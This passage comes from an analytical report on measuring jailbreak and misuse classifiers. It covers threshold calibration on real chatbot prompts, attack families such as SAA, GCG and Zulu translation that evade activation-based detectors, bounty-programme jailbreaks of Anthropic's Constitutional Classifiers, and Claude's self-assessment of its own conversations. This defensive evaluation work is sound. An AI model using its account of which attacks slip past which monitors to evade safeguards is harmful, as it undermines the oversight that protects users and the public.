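Many of the missed attacks worked. About two in five of the document injections succeeded against each of two small language models, and ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 53% to 68% of the successful ones. But Biswas used only 210 document injections, all from BIPIA, so injections from another source could give quite different miss rates.

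### How far an unseen dataset can stand in for live traffic

An unseen dataset resembles live traffic in one important way, because the classifier has had no chance to learn how it was collected and formatted. But it is not a sample of live traffic. Most of the attack datasets in Fomin's study were built in labs, so the 8-point gap mainly measures how well a classifier transfers from one lab's attacks to another's. The gap on live traffic could be larger or smaller.

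Two large datasets contain attacks by outsiders: the contest emails and mosscap, which comes from a password game. When these datasets were left out of training, the classifier caught 71.4% of the contest attacks and 79.4% of the mosscap attacks. Both rates are in the middle of the range for the lab-constructed sets, from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, so these results don't suggest that outsiders' attacks are always harder to catch. The classifier may also have been right not to flag some of the contest emails it missed, since about a fifth of the contest's first-phase entries contained no clear injection.

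The average also depends on how many prompts Fomin took from each dataset. BIPIA supplied 14% of the prompts because Fomin capped it at 15,000, so its share doesn't reflect how common such attacks are in real traffic. The false-positive rate also varied with the harmless text, from 0.4% on one set of everyday instructions to 17.4% on the Enron emails.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing also does not include attackers who adapt to the classifier. But it may be too strict, because the classifier cannot train on any data from the test dataset, while an operator can label some of its own traffic and add it to the training data. The results are most relevant to an operator who installs a classifier built elsewhere and has no labelled traffic of its own.

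## Thresholds, false alarms and attack coverage on real users' prompts

Fomin's classifier needed very different thresholds on different datasets. An operator with no attacks to test on can still set a threshold using only harmless prompts, by choosing what share of them to accept as false alarms. The threshold will work as intended only if those prompts resemble what users type. Researchers can check this with ToxicChat and WildChat, two public collections of prompts from chatbot users.

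### Who supplied the prompts

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled what people typed into an anonymous public demo of the chatbot Vicuna between 30 March and 12 April 2023. By using the demo, people consented to the terms on its website, which allowed the service to collect their conversations and distribute them under an open licence.

The collection contains 10,166 prompts. Lin and colleagues report that four researchers read and labelled 5,634 of them. They accepted the rest as harmless because Perspective, a widely used classifier for abusive comments, had given them very low scores. In a trial, this shortcut missed one toxic prompt out of 48. In the final labels, about 7% of the prompts are toxic and just under 2% are jailbreaks. "Toxic" mainly covers offensive, sexist or hateful text, not requests for dangerous instructions.

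ToxicChat includes only the first message of each conversation. It leaves out prompts of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English prompts. It also leaves out messages sent to ChatGPT and other large services, whose conversations the researchers couldn't obtain.

WildChat is much larger, and its users opted in explicitly. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account needed, through two chatbots on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In return, users agreed to the anonymous collection of their conversations and of the technical information their browsers sent with each request. The first million conversations date from April 2023 to April 2024. Ai2 warns that most users were developers or worked in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that required registration. Programming and misuse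 may therefore make up a larger share of WildChat than of conversations on a mainstream service.

A later release continues to July 2025 and includes each user's country, state and scrambled IP address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the data. It used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this "non-conversational activity". Anyone who sets a threshold using data from the later months may be fitting it to automated traffic.

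### Older classifiers on ToxicChat

In 2023, most toxicity classifiers had learned from social media, where people state their views. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions instead. Lin and colleagues found that the existing classifiers did badly on these prompts:

| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 11.7% | 10.5% | 84.3% |
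| Perspective | 2.7% | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 8.1% | 75.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 60.5% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 83.5% | 75.9% |

HateBERT caught many toxic prompts only because it flagged so much. Flagging prompts at random would have given a precision of at least 7%.

The last row shows how much training on the right kind of text helped. The same small model, RoBERTa, caught only 5% of the jailbreaks after training on six older datasets. But the ToxicChat version was trained on a random half of two weeks of prompts and tested on the other half, which inflates its score for the reasons Fomin's tests showed. All the classifiers here are 2023 versions, so their scores can't be applied to current ones.

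### Setting a threshold from harmless prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues used both collections to test four classifiers that, like Fomin's, read a language model's internal activity. They ran each classifier on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, all small open models.

They studied one of the classifiers, MTK, in most detail. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, designed it around the idea that a harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts as it passes through the model's layers, while a jailbreak moves between harmful and harmless ones. MTK compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, in three steps:

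1. At every layer, it ranks the 1,600 references by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt.
2. It averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful references are closer than any of them, it is 25.5.
3. It compares the resulting list of averages, one for each layer, with the lists that harmless prompts usually produce. The more unusual the list, the higher the score.

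GradSafe and a simple linear classifier also depend on reference examples. The fourth, HiddenDetect, looks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse. For comparison, Tehabsim and colleagues added a classifier that uses only the text and flags passages with high perplexity, meaning that a language model gives them a low probability. Gibberish usually has high perplexity.

The threshold for each classifier comes from a set of harmless prompts, called the calibration set:

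τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here τ is the threshold, C is the calibration set, s(x) is the score of prompt x, and α is the false-positive rate the operator will accept. Q₁₋α is the 1 − α quantile, the value that a fraction 1 − α of the scores fall at or below. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, ten prompts score above the threshold.

### Curated prompts set the threshold too low

Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions that people wrote for training language models. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%. On 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, it was two to five times as high:

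| Model that MTK reads | False-positive rate on ToxicChat | False alarms per million harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rate | 5.0% | 50,000 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 116,000 |
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 236,000 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 252,000 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 272,000 |

If 100 of a service's million prompts were attacks, a classifier that caught all of them but had the Mistral false-alarm rate would raise about 2,700 false alarms for each real attack.

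Results on WildChat were similar. With thresholds set on Dolly, the false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of classifier and model, in one case by only 0.2 points. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 4% of attacks.

Chance doesn't explain most of this. A threshold set on 200 prompts could by chance produce a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. For MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold. Hidden attacks among the supposedly harmless WildChat prompts, which were labeled by automatic tools, don't seem to be the cause either, since removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

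Part of the cause is that MTK and the linear classifier use other Dolly prompts as harmless reference examples, so Dolly prompts get unusually low scores and the threshold is too low. But the perplexity classifier, which has no reference examples, still flagged 12% to 17% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. Real prompts are apparently messier than curated ones in ways that affect several kinds of classifier.

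Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also cut the share of attacks caught, averaged over twelve families of attack, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. GCG, for example, is a program that searches for an effective string of characters to add to a request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 GCG attacks with the threshold set on Dolly and 18 with the one set on ToxicChat. Much of the protection in the first test had therefore depended on a higher false-positive rate than the operator intended.

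An operator who buys a classifier may not have set its threshold. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi points out that none of the classifiers screening live traffic offers a threshold with a statistical guarantee on false alarms. Punjabi proposes a test that provides one, assuming that a harmless prompt and its harmless paraphrases are interchangeable. A simpler precaution is to choose the calibration data carefully. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a threshold set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred better to the other collection than one set on Dolly, though neither transferred exactly.

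### How a high AUC can hide missed attacks

Zhang and colleagues also used harmless ToxicChat prompts in their main comparison, where MTK had an average AUC of about 0.94. That average does not measure how many attacks MTK would catch at a given false-positive rate.

The clearest example is SAA, an attack that combines a handwritten template with a string of characters found by random search. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA but flagged only 0.2% of the attacks (one out of 500) at the ToxicChat threshold. On average, the attacks scored higher than 91.8% of harmless prompts, but an attack had to score higher than about 97% of them to be flagged. Most of the SAA attacks had similar scores, between those two levels.

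When scores bunch together like this, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks are caught. On Llama-2, the share of SAA attacks caught rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Mistral, MTK caught all 500 attacks at the 5% target but only one at the 1% target.

The 500 SAA attacks all contain the same harmful request, which could make their scores similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built another 850 attacks, each with a different request. MTK still caught only 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When they removed the added string of characters, MTK caught more than 93% on both Llama models but only 6.7% on Vicuna, so the string was preventing detection on the Llama models.

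SAA was not the only attack to escape in this way. In 11 of the 16 combinations of model and internal classifier, at least one family of 50 or more attacks had an AUC of 0.85 or higher while the classifier caught less than 20% of them at the 5% target. Leaving out SAA reduces the number only to nine. A stricter limit on false alarms lowered the results much further:

| Classifier | AUC | Attacks caught, 5% target | Attacks caught, 1% target |
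|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear classifier | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |

Each range covers the four language models, and each figure is an average over the twelve families. No internal classifier caught more than 41.6% at the 1% target. The table isn't a fair ranking, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for some or all of the models.

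The averages also depend on how the researchers divided the attacks into families. Three of the twelve families are versions of one method, PAP, which uses persuasive language. Together they contain 100 attacks but account for a quarter of the average, while the 500 attacks from AutoDAN account for a twelfth.

Xin and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about classifiers in general, partly because they allowed more false alarms, such as GradSafe's 12%. They also found that the attacks best at evading classifiers were less successful overall. Tehabsim and colleagues counted every attack prompt that a classifier missed, whether or not it would have worked. When they checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only three contained help that somebody could act on. The low catch rates therefore don't show how much harm the missed prompts would cause.

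### Forum jailbreaks compared with lab-constructed attacks

MTK caught between 72.5% and 96.3% of real users' forum jailbreaks in the collection by Shen and colleagues, and did worse on many of the lab-constructed attacks. This suggests that laboratory tests don't generally make classifiers look better than they are. If they did, the real users' jailbreaks should have been among the hardest to catch. The table gives the share caught with the 5% threshold set on ToxicChat.

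| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum jailbreaks | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| AutoDAN (templates evolved by a program) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| GCG | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Zulu (translation into a less common language) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
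| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |

Of the twelve families, the forum jailbreaks were the easiest to catch on Llama-2, second easiest on Mistral, third on Llama-3 and sixth on Vicuna.

The test used only 80 forum jailbreak prompts. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 81% on Vicuna and from about 90% to 99% on Llama-2. Forum prompts are often copies or slight variations of one another, which would increase the uncertainty. A bigger test was possible, since *JBShield* (2025) used 850 prompts from the same collection. Still, sampling error can't explain why the rate on Llama-2 was 96% for forum jailbreaks but 3% for Zulu attacks.

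The prompts date from 2023 and include some of the best-known jailbreaks. Developers have since trained many classifiers on them, but MTK uses no jailbreaks as references, so such training can't directly explain its result. The language models' own training data might have included the prompts, but this explanation is also unconvincing because MTK did best with Llama-2, which came out in July 2023, before people had posted many of the prompts.

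A likelier reason is their style. Forum jailbreaks from that period were often long role-plays with elaborate rules, and MTK flags prompts that look unusual compared with ordinary harmless ones. The people who wrote them were also targeting ChatGPT, while programs such as GCG can tune an attack to the model under test. A short, ordinary-looking request from a user in 2026 might be much harder to catch.

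The result may also be specific to this test. In the original paper by Zhang and colleagues, forum jailbreaks had the second-lowest AUC of ten attacks for MTK on both Llama models. Tehabsim and colleagues used a later release of the software and a different set of harmless prompts, either of which could have changed the attacks' ranking. Other classifiers in the original paper did much worse on forum jailbreaks. HiddenDetect's AUC was 0.50 on Llama-3, no better than guessing, and 0.34 on Mistral, where it averaged 0.79 over the ten attacks.

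The forum result shows that attacks from real users are not always harder to catch than those constructed in a lab. It is weak evidence that they are easier to catch as a rule, because it covers one classifier and a small sample of old, famous prompts.

### How fixing one gap can open another

An operator who learns that MTK misses SAA could add SAA attacks to MTK's harmful references. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful references with SAA attacks that were not in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold each time to keep the 5% target. In each cell, the first figure is the share of SAA attacks caught, and the second is the average share caught across the other eleven families.

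| Harmful references | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA references solved the original problem but lowered the average for the other attacks by six or seven points. The smaller fall on Llama-2 probably had little to do with SAA, because the ordinary replacements caused a similar fall. On Mistral, MTK caught fewer SAA attacks than before, and its average for the other attacks fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

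MTK's scoring method suggests why this happens. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA attacks had fewer of the original harmful references near them than ordinary harmless prompts did. Adding SAA references puts harmful examples close to those attacks, which makes them stand out. But the reference bank stays the same size, so other attacks may lose nearby harmful references and look more ordinary. The new references also change the scores of harmless prompts. If some of these rise, the threshold has to rise too, and attacks that used to score just above it go unflagged.

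When the researchers kept the same test prompts but drew new references at random from the same sources, the share of SAA attacks caught on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The median across 50 random settings was 30.3%. The 100% for Mistral in the table of attack families comes from the settings in MTK's public release. Those settings had the highest average AUC of all those tried on three of the models and the second highest on Llama-2. A single published result may therefore be a poor guide to what an operator will get after choosing new references.

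On Llama-2, part of MTK's apparent ability to recognise SAA came from a few badly formatted entries among the harmful references. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUC for SAA.

Adding a second classifier may be a safer way to close this gap. The perplexity classifier caught every SAA attack on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, even at the 1% target, because the strings SAA adds look so improbable. But it caught only a quarter of the SAA attacks on Vicuna and did poorly on attacks written in fluent language. Its false alarms would also add to those of the first classifier, so an operator using both would have to set stricter thresholds for flagging prompts to keep the total the same.

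## Anthropic's classifiers, from synthetic tests to live conversations

Researchers outside AI companies have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, but a company that runs a chatbot can test its classifiers on its own live traffic. Anthropic has published results for three systems that protect its Claude models. It developed the first two largely with synthetic data, text that language models write for training or testing. In the third, Claude assesses its own conversations.

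### A nuclear classifier and its synthetic test

In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate weapons development from harmless talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

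Neither side could give the other realistic test data, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic used the results to refine the classifier, and the two organizations repeated the cycle.

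In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. If c is the share that were concerning, then:

0.962 = 0.948 × c + 1 × (1 − c)

This gives a c of about 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. Concerning conversations are rare in live traffic, where a classifier that flagged nothing would be more than 96.2% accurate.

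The zero false positives also come from few prompts. If the test had 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 2.7% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Even a test with 999 prompts couldn't rule out a rate of 1.1%, which would mean 11,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's live traffic and did find false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified their conversations as harmless because it had more context. This step can correct false alarms, but it can't find missed attacks because it only receives conversations the classifier flagged.

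Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no true-positive or false-positive rate for them. In its one example of a correct detection, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers didn't know the classifier was running, so they couldn't have adapted to it. This makes the example a useful blind test, but their prompts were still lab-constructed attacks.

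### Training and testing Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its next system on many more attacks, including thousands of hours of attempts by outsiders. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, they should block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and replies in each category. The researchers varied the wording and added jailbreaks. They also used ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors instead of Claude's users.

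They set the thresholds partly using WildChat, so real users' prompts influenced how often the classifiers would raise false positives. For multi-turn conversations, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of added false positives.

For the main automated test, the researchers disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with many combinations of jailbreak methods. They tested on 5,681 attempts that used methods missing from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of these, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%. An attempt also failed if the model itself refused or gave too little detail, so the second figure is not the classifiers' true-positive rate. Although the methods were new to the classifiers, the attempts all used the same ten questions.

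Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on nearly all questions in a subject. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. In the best reports, participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading.

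But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it unusable as a product. Later versions refused far less:

| Version | Evidence that it stops attacks | Effect on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 405 invited participants found no universal jailbreak | Refused about 44% |
| Improved version, same subjects | Stopped most of a sample of the participants' attacks, replayed | About 1.74% false positives |
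| Improved version, chemical weapons only | Stopped over 95% of the held-out synthetic attacks | Added 0.38 points to refusals |

The strongest evidence about human attackers therefore comes from a different version of the classifiers than the one that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

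Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later challenge with a different outcome, in which members of the public attacked another version of the classifiers, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four went on to get answers to all eight. The four took an average of 50 hours, and none took less than 33. Finding a universal jailbreak was difficult, but the first group's failure didn't show that it was impossible.

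### The 2026 successor

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens traffic in two stages. The first is a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. They also had people attack it for an estimated 1,736 hours.

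The paper compares four systems. A "high-risk" jailbreak is one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts | Live refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
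| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. But their own implementation of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the apparent improvement came before the new design. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only about 3.5% of the computing power the previous generation's classifiers used.

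The evidence that it resists attacks better is weaker than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If each discovery were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions by then.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either the two-stage version or the final system. But outside experts did find some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular testing by human attackers because developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their classifiers to a limited set of cases.

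Comparing such results between companies would be even harder because, as Anthropic notes in a later proposal for rating jailbreaks, there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. A stricter definition of "high-risk" would have lowered the counts in the table without any change to the classifiers.

### Why a low refusal rate can hide missed attacks

A refusal rate combines attacks that the classifier stopped with harmless requests that it stopped by mistake, so it reveals neither number. Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations are attacks. Two invented classifiers could both refuse 0.05% of conversations:

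| | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95 | 5 | 405 | 500 |
| Classifier B | 5 | 95 | 495 | 500 |

Classifier B misses 19 times as many attacks, but the refusal rate does not reflect this. Estimating the misses requires examining conversations that the classifier passed, for instance a random sample.

The refusal rate is much more useful for judging the burden on ordinary users. At 0.05%, at most 500 conversations in a million can be false alarms. But an average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few people, such as a biologist whose work is regularly blocked. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, which most Claude users rarely ask. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a critique of Anthropic's newer safeguards, also complains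 that the company's constitutional classifiers have tended to produce many false positives.

### How reported jailbreaks improve the classifiers

Anthropic's safeguards report compares results on lab-constructed attacks and on attacks from its bounty programme. Before releasing a new version of the classifiers in 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test examples. The new version blocked 99.7% of these examples. It also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks that outsiders had submitted against an early version, while the previous system blocked 93.1% of those attacks.

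The new version thus missed 0.3% of the lab-constructed attacks and 1.7% of the outsiders' bounty attacks, nearly six times the share. The difference is small in absolute terms, and authorship isn't the only difference between the two sets. Anthropic had selected the bounty attacks because they drew detailed answers, which should make them harder to stop. But the outsiders had written those attacks against an early version, so none tried to exploit weaknesses specific to the new one.

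The classifiers did less well on two public tests of potentially dangerous biological knowledge, blocking the question or its answer in 64.6% of cases on one and 72.3% on the other. Both tests leave out the most hazardous material, so Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to block everything, and the unblocked share is hard to read as a miss rate. In an internal trial about planning an attack, the classifiers blocked the question or its answer in every case.

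When somebody reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have language models write many variations of it and train the classifier on them. To test this, it split about 16,000 prompts from the first group of invited attackers into an earlier and a later half. Training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the attacks by date, as Piet and colleagues did, kept the classifier from training on later ones. But the later half came from the same programme, had the same target questions, and was written against the old classifier. The 0.53% doesn't measure how well the attackers would have done after discovering that their methods no longer worked.

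The retraining also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier became more likely to flag biology in general. Anthropic suggests adding more harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data.

Creating the new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours, though deployment can take days. Anthropic must first learn about the jailbreak, which it does through paid reports, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and slower classifiers that search past conversations for signs of a successful jailbreak. It planned to run those slower classifiers on the bounty participants' traffic too. Because Anthropic knows the participants are attacking the system, it would have a rare chance to measure how many successful attackers its monitoring misses.

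Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. This forecast doesn't cover jailbreaks that people keep private, which Anthropic considered a less likely threat because an attacker would need to find or buy one well before anybody else reported it.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

The first two systems focus on weapons. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to look for a much wider range of misuse. After Claude replies to a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

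This assessment takes little extra computation because the system can reuse the work Claude has just done to process the conversation. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

Anthropic trained Claude for the task in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. In the second, Claude practised in simulated conversations and scored higher when it labelled the harm correctly and when its priority rating was close to the stronger model's.

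On Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the total refusal rate of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers on live traffic. Refusing that many harmless requests would annoy users, but self-assessment doesn't block anything. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

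Grouping the flags can remove many chance errors. If a harmless account has 20 conversations in a day and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000. Real errors are less independent, because a security researcher or crime novelist may have many conversations that look suspicious for the same reason.

Self-assessment did much worse in a test where it blocked requests immediately. According to 凤凰网, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts failed and try again. Attackers don't get this feedback when the assessment is hidden. Similarly, an email attacker in Microsoft's contest would have struggled without the website's reports on each entry.

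### Agreement with another classifier is not accuracy

The 78% and 94% measure how often self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier, not how much of all real misuse it catches. Zhang and colleagues treated the stronger classifier's flags as the correct answers because live conversations arrive without correct labels, and having people read enough of them would be slow and intrusive.

Suppose 1,000 conversations contain real misuse, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them without raising any false alarms. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. The test treats the other 200 as harmless. The true result depends on what self-assessment does with them:

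| Self-assessment of the 200 missed cases | Real misuse caught | Agreement score | Extra "false positives" recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags none | 62.4% | 78% | 0 |
| Flags half | 72.4% | 78% | 100 |
| Flags all | 82.4% | 78% | 200 |

In the last row, self-assessment catches more misuse than the stronger classifier, but the test counts the extra detections as mistakes. Repeating the stronger classifier's false alarms would also raise self-assessment's score. The 94% for high-priority cases is encouraging because these cases matter most, but it also excludes any that the stronger classifier didn't flag.

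The training makes shared mistakes more likely. 凤凰网 reports that Claude can inherit blind spots from the stronger model it learns from. A high agreement score can't reveal shared mistakes, because a harmful conversation that both classifiers miss is counted as correctly labeled harmless.

Two other experiments in the same account suggest that Claude isn't simply memorising examples. Among four models of different sizes, the share of misuse caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from training, the share of those cases that Claude caught hardly fell. Fomin's classifier, by contrast, did much worse on harmful requests when both datasets of them were left out of its training. Claude's general training already covered fraud extensively, which may explain the difference.

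### Misuse that the other classifiers missed

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that one customer using Claude through its programming interface accounted for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the case to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also helped Anthropic find a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust before taking their money.

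These discoveries are stronger evidence that self-assessment adds something useful than the agreement scores are. They also show that a company can run several classifiers and still miss misuse on a very large scale. But they don't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how much misuse escaped all of the methods.

The child-abuse case also shows why it matters whether a company counts conversations or attackers. Suppose a classifier flags all 100,000 violations by one customer but misses 1,000 other people who each make one harmful request. It catches 99% of the violations but only one of the 1,001 offenders. Nightly grouping is well suited to finding the large customer but could easily overlook the other 1,000, even if Claude had flagged some of their requests.

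The programmer Andrew O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak which persuades Claude to help may also affect its later judgement of the conversation. A separate classifier may understand less of the conversation, but the jailbreak hasn't already influenced it. The recent discoveries show that self-assessment can succeed where purpose-built classifiers fail, so the two methods seem to make different mistakes. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's reasoning can't override.

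Anthropic also relied on a model's judgement when it investigated a failure of its biological safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and another 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review does not show how much harmful material Sonnet 5 missed among the millions of other messages.

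## Constructed tests compared with samples of live conversations

A random sample of live conversations can reveal misuse that the classifier missed and that Anthropic's review of flagged transcripts could not find, because a harmless-looking conversation is as likely to be included as a suspicious one. It can also show whether a constructed test accurately reflects real use.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

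OpenAI samples live conversations to predict, before release, how often a new model will give harmful or deceptive replies. This method, called deployment simulation, tests the model rather than a misuse classifier. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares randomly chosen real prompts with real prompts chosen for their difficulty. Developers also have to choose between these two kinds of prompts when they test misuse classifiers.

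The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A language model with fixed instructions, called a grader, labels the replies in each known category. The share it labels as misbehaviour is the prediction.
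5. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's live replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

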